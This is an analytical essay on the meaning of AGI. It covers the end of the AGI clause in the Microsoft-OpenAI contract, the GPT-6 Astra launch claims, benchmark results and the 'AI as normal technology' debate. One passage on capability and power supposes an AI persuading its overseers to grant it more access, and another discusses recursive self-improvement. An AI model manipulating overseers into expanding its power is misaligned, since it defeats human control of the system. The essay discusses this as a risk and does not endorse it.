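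The same agreement had already removed the most drastic consequence of declaring AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The remaining consequences mostly concerned money, exclusivity and access to research methods, and the next revision dealt with the first two.

| Term | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
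| Programmers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI models through Azure | None |

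Microsoft's announcement of 27 April 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, does not contain the term AGI, and neither does the matching post by OpenAI (2026). According to the relevant passage, OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied, and journalists reached the same conclusion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed it in September, telling reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", as quoted by the blog Tech Trenches.

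Reports from July 2026 describe no new revision after April's. On 28 July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but the terms in the article are those of April. In August, Lu still dated the latest revision to April.

The immediate cause of the AGI clause's removal seems to have been a dispute over cloud computing, rather than the difficulty of defining AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relies on The Information, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would breach the Azure contract. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models, and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a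 share of what it earned from reselling them.

Still, both companies said the new agreement was meant to provide certainty and greater predictability, and payments that might stop on a contested finding that AGI had arrived are hard to predict. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which includes both its share of OpenAI's revenue and its sales of services. Lu notes that analysts want to know how much came from each. If even a fifth was revenue share, a dispute over whether AGI had arrived would have put nearly $5 billion a year at stake.

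### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after training it on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas in its largest training run up to then. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and ended the press briefing with the words quoted in the headline. Brockman left readers to decide whether the model counted as AGI, but added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

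This was a personal opinion, and OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, as Android Authority pointed out. When a reporter asked whether the company was making a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He instead described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

Brockman's reason for choosing this moment was computer use, which Fortune (2026) reports he considered the possible start of the AGI era. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he explained that AI models had previously needed a purpose-built connector for each piece of software, and that many programs offered no way to build one. A model that can read a screen and work a mouse and keyboard can in principle operate any software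 a person can. That is a good argument that Astra is more general than its predecessors, at least in the range of tasks it can attempt, but it doesn't establish how well a model has to do those tasks to count as AGI.

In the same interview, Brockman recalled how much he admired Alan Turing's 1950 paper, because Turing saw that "intelligent" had no clear definition and replaced the question with a test that people could run. He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that perhaps the previous model had crossed most people's threshold, or Astra had, or the next one would, but he did not propose a test for AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic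 work. Results on that benchmark would have been more relevant to the charter's definition of AGI than most of what OpenAI published.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim more bluntly, posting "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year and points to his commercial motive. That motive doesn't make him wrong, but he gave readers nothing to check. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

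### Astra and the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the conference series that grew out of the 2008 Memphis meeting, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks how many human jobs a machine could do. Others involve making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, learning Atari games, controlling robots, driving cars and making scientific discoveries without supervision.

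Astra had results on only part of this list. OpenAI and outside testers had measured its reasoning, web browsing, software engineering, computer use, cybersecurity, science and office work. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived is therefore extrapolating beyond the tests Astra has taken.

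The most striking result was the gap between Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one that preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself.

With the standard setup, Astra's score also depended heavily on how much reasoning it did, ranging from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that with the standard setup it mainly struggled to keep track of what it had worked out. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage without the adapted setup.

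ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had tested before launching the benchmark. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency, which is also central to its definition of AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

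Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. A machine that cannot learn simple games as people do is presumably not AGI, but one that can may still lack many other abilities. The test is therefore useful to researchers but unsuitable as a trigger. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in the term.

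The alternative is a list of tests with a rule for combining them. Marcus wrote one with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus referred to these criteria in his answer to Huang.

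Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The first objection has some force, because three of the tasks call for Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries. A machine that failed those three and did everything else perfectly would score seven and fall short, as would nearly every human. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped to develop the ten-domain definition of October 2025 and did not rely on it here. If one careful critic can use two standards within a year, a court would have trouble knowing which one the parties to a contract meant.

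### What researchers think is missing

Experts disagree much more about whether Astra is AGI than about what it can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas would not single out Astra, because he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. But people who lose their speech through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, which makes it hard to argue that other abilities depend on language. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently from people and do not cleanly separate language from reasoning.

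Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. By itself, this is an odd objection to a system that is supposed to match human beings, because matching Goertzel would be a considerable achievement. His more serious objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how current models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less.

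Bach and ARC Prize both care about efficient learning, but ARC Prize counts only the moves a model makes in a new game after training. Bach also counts the training itself, which for a language model includes much of the internet. Astra beats most people on ARC Prize's measure but does far worse than they do on Bach's. Bach's standard is reasonable for a scientist who wants to understand intelligence, but an employer choosing between hiring a person and running a model would have little reason to care how much text the model was trained on.

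They also disagree about memory. Ben Thompson, who conducted the Stratechery interview, suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning as it works. Brockman thought it didn't matter whether a system that adapts to its user stores what it learns in its weights (the numbers set during training) or in a file of notes, and notes had worked far better than OpenAI expected. Under the ten-domain definition, such notes are only a workaround for a missing faculty, whereas Brockman treats them as an engineering choice.

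### A direction without a boundary

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with people who conclude from all this that the term is empty. He argues that a term can point in a clear direction even if its boundary is vague. Similarly, two climbers can agree on which way is up even if they disagree about where a hill becomes a mountain. ARC Prize made this kind of judgment about Astra when it called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI.

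Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts much of this but thinks the term is no longer useful. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. From far away, a person can point at the cloud and everyone will look the same way, but up close the ideas lie in different places, so pointing no longer works. As evidence, she cites people who announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

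Irving and Toner perhaps disagree less than they seem to, because how much the vagueness matters depends on how near the boundary is and what someone wants to do there. But Toner's point also weakens the idea of AGI as a direction. When AI could do very little, nearly any improvement was a step towards AGI. In late 2026 a developer who accepts Bach's view would work on learning from less data, one who accepts Goertzel's would work on creativity, and one who uses the coffee test would build a robot. Aiming "towards AGI" is no longer enough to decide which of these to do first. Neither argument makes AGI workable as a trigger in a contract or law, which has to take effect on a particular day.

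### What the announcements set off

The announcements had no legal consequences. The Next Web reviewed the rules that applied to Astra and found that none depended on AGI. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies up to 30 days' access before a broad release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified benchmarks. Brockman said that the government had looked at Astra and asked for no changes, but the release did not require government approval. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models already on the market if the documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert.

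Astra's hacking abilities did affect how OpenAI released it. Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August OpenAI judged that Astra might reach that level and slowed the release to do more safety testing. When the model came out, only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor.

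That threshold worked as a trigger where AGI did not, because it specifies one ability that testers can gather evidence about, and OpenAI had decided in advance that reaching the threshold would require stronger safeguards. Its obvious weakness is that OpenAI writes the rule, runs the tests and decides whether its own model has met the standard. An outside panel like the one in the old Microsoft contract would be more useful here than it was for AGI, because the experts would know what to look for.

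The announcement did not change the payments between OpenAI and Microsoft either. Had Brockman said "I think we're there" on OpenAI's behalf a year earlier, his statement would have been a claim on a great deal of Microsoft's money, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the revised contract and the AGI announcement and finds the timing suspicious. But OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI under the old terms, so the new ones did not create a motive. They did remove the scrutiny, because a panel no longer has to agree. The result is close to what people who regard AI as a normal technology had predicted, that a declaration of AGI would change nothing. Investors had acted on the idea of AGI well before anyone announced its arrival, and Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars.

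As of April 2026, OpenAI's charter still contained one provision triggered by AGI, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and start helping it. Willison found that month that the text had not changed since 2019 or earlier. Brockman's remarks make the promise difficult to apply. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI probably got there first and the promise has lapsed. If AGI is still a model or two away, rivals with comparable systems may already be close enough to qualify for OpenAI's help. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI launched Astra, and OpenAI was still competing with all three.

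## AGI as a turning point: the argument that AI is a normal technology

The AGI announcements of September 2026 changed very little. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted this sixteen months earlier in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argued that if a company declared it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to do anything differently. They were responding to the excitement about o3, an OpenAI model that some commentators were already calling a kind of AGI.

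They argue that declarations of AGI are empty and, further, that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, so there is no moment of arrival to announce. The quiet reaction in 2026 is weaker evidence for this second claim, because little would follow from Brockman's remark whether he was right and AGI makes no sudden difference or he was simply too early.

### The contrast with the atomic bomb

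People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" are comparing AGI development to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan think the bomb made sense as a milestone because its explosion proved that it worked and its effects were immediate. Its use helped to end the war and then reordered world politics. By contrast, they expect AGI to be unobservable and to have no immediate impact, and they are unsure whether it would transform the economy even in the long run.

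To explain why nobody could be sure that AGI had arrived, they imagine a successor to o3 with the same design but far more competence. It always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. Such a system would meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. People would disagree about whether to call it AGI, roughly as they did with Astra.

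The contrast with the bomb is slightly too simple. The test explosion in New Mexico did not end the war, and people still had to decide to use the bomb. It changed the world quickly because one government could make that decision, whereas electricity depended on separate decisions by countless factory owners, landlords and town councils. The speed of AI's effects may likewise depend on how many people have to change what they do first. Changing how hospitals are run requires a great many people to work differently, but a state needs very few to attack another country's computer networks. Kapoor and Narayanan mention in a footnote that they do not analyse military AI, which is a large omission from an argument that relies on comparing AI with a weapon.

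### Three kinds of definition

Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests. They think all three kinds fail, for different reasons.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan like that a system meeting this definition would obviously matter. But they consider it a category error to test for this in a laboratory, because the definition describes the state of the world. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Kapoor and Narayanan think people should not and will not allow this. If so, no AI could do the whole job, however capable it was. Laboratories also cannot imitate real workplaces well enough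 to show in advance whether a system would meet the definition. An impact definition can therefore be applied only after AI has spread through the economy, which is too late for a warning.

Other researchers define AGI by how a system works internally, such as whether it understands causes or learns skills as people do. These properties are hard to observe, so researchers use behavioural tests like Turing's, and engineers then build systems that pass the tests without having the properties they were meant to detect. AI's abilities are also very uneven, so it could transform much of the economy while still lacking some of a toddler's understanding of the world. A definition that requires humanlike internals might therefore be met long after the effects it was supposed to signal.

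Most definitions of AGI concern behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can work towards such a target without making anything useful. This standard is too weak, whereas standards based on a system's impact or internal properties are too strict.

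These arguments work well against a single threshold called AGI, but they do not show that capability thresholds are useless. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes plans to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system, which would identify when agents cross thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. It calls these thresholds necessary for impact but not always sufficient. This position is sensible but weaker than the subtitle of the May essay, which denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

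### Capability and power

The argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. A system's power depends on what people let it act on. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate this with the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He then adds that the system can take actions on the internet, order materials and direct experiments, which somebody has to permit.

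If AI's power depends on its permissions, no level of capability automatically puts it beyond human control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. Narayanan was still defending the distinction between capability and power in an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

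*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long reply, objects that intelligence and power have always gone together. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people, such as physicists. Its more practical objection, which I think is stronger, is that people are already handing power to AI. The American armed forces use it widely, many individuals let it answer their messages, and competing laboratories have reasons to tolerate errors. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that people can withhold power from a capable system, but that doesn't mean they will.

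The distinction would also matter less if a system could persuade its overseers to give it more access. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The reply cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human opponents in one-to-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. But listeners lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, a weakness Kapoor and Narayanan had already criticised in persuasion tests, so their prediction remains open.

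### The claim that diffusion takes decades

The economic half of the argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Its fullest statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks before their essay on milestones. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

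Narayanan's slides for a talk based on the essay divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models remove only the first limit. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to get through the later stages. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long.

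Some of the delay comes from having to learn in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of training against itself, whereas Waymo's cars have been in development for about twenty years because each stage needed painstaking trials on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that helps determine its own future. In MacKenzie and Wajcman's terms, they mainly reject the theory of society, that technical change determines how people will live. They are closer to accepting the theory of technology, since they expect capabilities to keep increasing and think knowledge of how to build models spreads too quickly for any country to keep a long lead. They say technical progress is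 easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The essay was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

"Diffusion takes decades" combines two claims, that bottlenecks exist and that they last for decades, and the first could be true without the second. A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole process, so speeding up other steps adds little to the final output. Two 2026 studies of programmers help to separate the two claims. Software is a demanding test for Kapoor and Narayanan because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulatory barriers.

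### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the activity of more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, because many of those developers were using AI privately.

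The study covers autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that edit code under supervision, and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three, from the smallest unit of work to finished software.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
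| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by the factor

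(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for scarce human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which means more code is a poor substitute for that effort. If θ were 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

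This is good quantitative evidence for bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that they will last, because the ceiling depends on human effort remaining necessary at the next stage. In the same model, a stage that AI could complete without human review would have no such ceiling. The effect on releases also rose from 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three tools.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the additional apps were poor or people needed more time to find them, and the data do not show which. The study did not directly measure software quality, and its marketplace data exclude software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, although the researchers checked their method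 by applying it to coding tools that do not use AI.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) used records from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to control for factors that affected everyone.

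Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, but the company reached its target only in the tenth month. The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the study cannot determine how much of it AI caused. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes they later reversed did not rise.

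Human review did not keep pace. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would not detect faults that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain.

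The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It did not limit spending on the tools, and the gain was small and statistically insignificant in its older code. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. They compare the delay to that of office computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work and trained people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to follow this pattern.

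The timescale fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view less well. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90% in roughly a year, and the company rebuilt its review process over the same period. Demirer and colleagues' model holds human effort fixed, but this company made up for the shortage of reviewers by having AI do much of the reviewing. By the end, it was approving some changes automatically. This gave AI more power in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, and the company did it to meet a business target, although they had expected business incentives to protect oversight.

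### More than a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Kapoor and Narayanan respond to such figures by saying that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but what matters is how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor had also pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

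The distinction is sound, but those figures are old. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. It also argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years, are better comparisons than the personal computer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The number of users shows that access is no longer much of an obstacle, but little about how long hospitals, courts or schools will take to reorganise.

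### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

People had to redesign work around earlier technologies before those technologies could spread. Electric motors could not rearrange a factory, but AI might write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, train the staff and check the results. If so, better capabilities would shorten the later stages as well as the first. Slow diffusion is the first of six claims that Scott Alexander disputes in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the disagreement depends entirely on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. When a task is hard to automate, developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

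Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, answer that much knowledge work is a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the execution layer, but they think that better capabilities alone will not overcome resistance in the other two. As an example of how long institutions can resist change, their guide cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. But air traffic control has no competitors. A software company that insists on human review may lose customers to one that does not, so its resistance may be weaker.

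*AI is Not Normal Technology* largely concedes the point about speed, accepting that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about the technology. A transition could take fifty years and still be unlike any before it. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it does not affect the narrower claim that AGI will not be a sudden turning point.

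### A lead inside the laboratory

A more serious objection is that some uses of AI need hardly any diffusion. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. If the model helps to build a better one, which then does the same, the laboratory could gain a large lead while the rest of the economy barely changes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that within a year or two automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that a lead of a few months means little if diffusion takes decades. That would no longer hold if the lead kept growing, especially in military or cyber operations, where a few decisions are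 enough to put a capability to use.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including the cost of computing power, data that developers can collect only in the real world, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in laws and organisations, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

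But they have never ruled the possibility out, and they now give it more attention. In May 2025 they wrote that they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement might cause some discontinuities in impact, and that the world needed early warning of it. That September they explained that they had not discussed it much because they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, though they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", giving recursive self-improvement as an example, but maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation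 and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need better evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a system might count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI. They can therefore deny that AGI is a turning point while allowing that self-improvement may be one. A government that wants a warning has good reason to measure how much AI research has been automated instead of waiting for somebody to declare AGI.

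### Whether the diffusion claim is itself determinist

Kapoor and his co-authors apply the label "technological determinism" to the view that superintelligence will transform society by removing every bottleneck. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, find an implicit determinism in the belief that AI has an internal logic that favours automation, and argue that developers could aim to assist workers instead. Yet the claim that "diffusion takes decades" also sounds like a law, because it is stated without conditions, and *AI as Normal Technology* describes the speed of diffusion as "inherently limited" by how fast people and institutions can adapt.

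The argument that AI is a normal technology is not technological determinism in the usual sense, because it makes society set the pace for technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also urge governments to adopt policies that promote diffusion, which would be pointless if nothing could alter its speed. But they treat a pattern from a few earlier technologies as a limit on AI, and they say that no country can escape it overnight, however quickly it changes its policies. Anyone who doubts that the history of computing power can predict when AGI will arrive has similar reasons to doubt that the history of electricity can predict how long AI will take to spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

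Kapoor and Narayanan call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they advise businesses not to rush to adopt half-finished AI products. If businesses take the advice, adoption will be slower and the forecast will look more accurate, which would make it self-fulfilling. This is legitimate as advocacy, but it makes the forecast harder to test. They also make it harder to test by describing their core thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. Their estimate of decades could turn out to be wrong, but the thesis that a long causal chain separates capability from impact is compatible with almost any speed of change.

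The claim is easier to defend as a conditional forecast that diffusion will take decades if people keep deciding and checking for themselves. They may well be required to do so in much of medicine and law. The company that He and colleagues studied had no such requirement, and it handed much of its checking to AI within a year.

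## Putting a date on AGI: Kurzweil's curve and the AI 2027 scenario

People who put a date on AGI usually extrapolate from past growth in computing power or in AI models' abilities, much as Narayanan and Kapoor extrapolate from the history of electricity to predict that AI will spread slowly. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that forecasters disagree less about AI itself than about how technology changes in general.

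People who expect AI to transform society have been called "transformationalists", and people who doubt it "skeptics". Only strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable. Weak transformationalists consider it likely if some conditions hold. Nick Bostrom took this position in 2009, on the conditions that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but fit different curves to the past. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such long-range predictions are not worth making.

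### Exponentials and S-curves

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known strong transformationalist. According to his "law of accelerating returns", technology as a whole improves exponentially, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, an event he calls the Singularity. The historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

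Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each one follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. But he thinks that a new technology takes over before the old one stalls and that each S-curve is steeper than the last, so overall growth stays exponential. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the Singularity our "destiny".

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, objects that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit. An apparent exponential may therefore be the lower half of one very large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

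Past data cannot easily settle this. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, and each logistic has a matching exponential that it follows closely at first:

Exponential: E(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀))

Logistic: L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the moment when the logistic reaches half its ceiling. Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives L/E = 1 − L/K. The logistic therefore falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. The table shows a quantity that at first doubles every year and has a ceiling of 100.

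| Years from the halfway point | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.8% |
| −4 | 6.25 | 5.88 | 5.9% |
| −2 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| +2 | 400 | 80 | 80% |

A forecaster whose data stopped seven years before the halfway point would need measurements accurate to better than 1% to notice any bend. Nearly the same early data would also fit a ceiling of 1,000, in which case growth would reach its halfway point more than three years later.

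Even when growth has visibly slowed, it may not be clear where it will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to stabilise at around 72% of the population. It has since passed 90%. Modis had said that the figure was notional, and internet use is an easy case because it cannot exceed 100% of the population. Smartphones, which spread soon afterwards, probably account for some of the difference. If so, Modis missed the kind of takeover by a new technology that Kurzweil describes, although one such takeover does not show that there will always be another.

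Fisher and Severini conclude that assuming S-curves everywhere is no more scientific than assuming exponentials everywhere. Both assumptions leave out what causes the growth. The cause is fairly well known for Moore's law, which Kurzweil used as a template.

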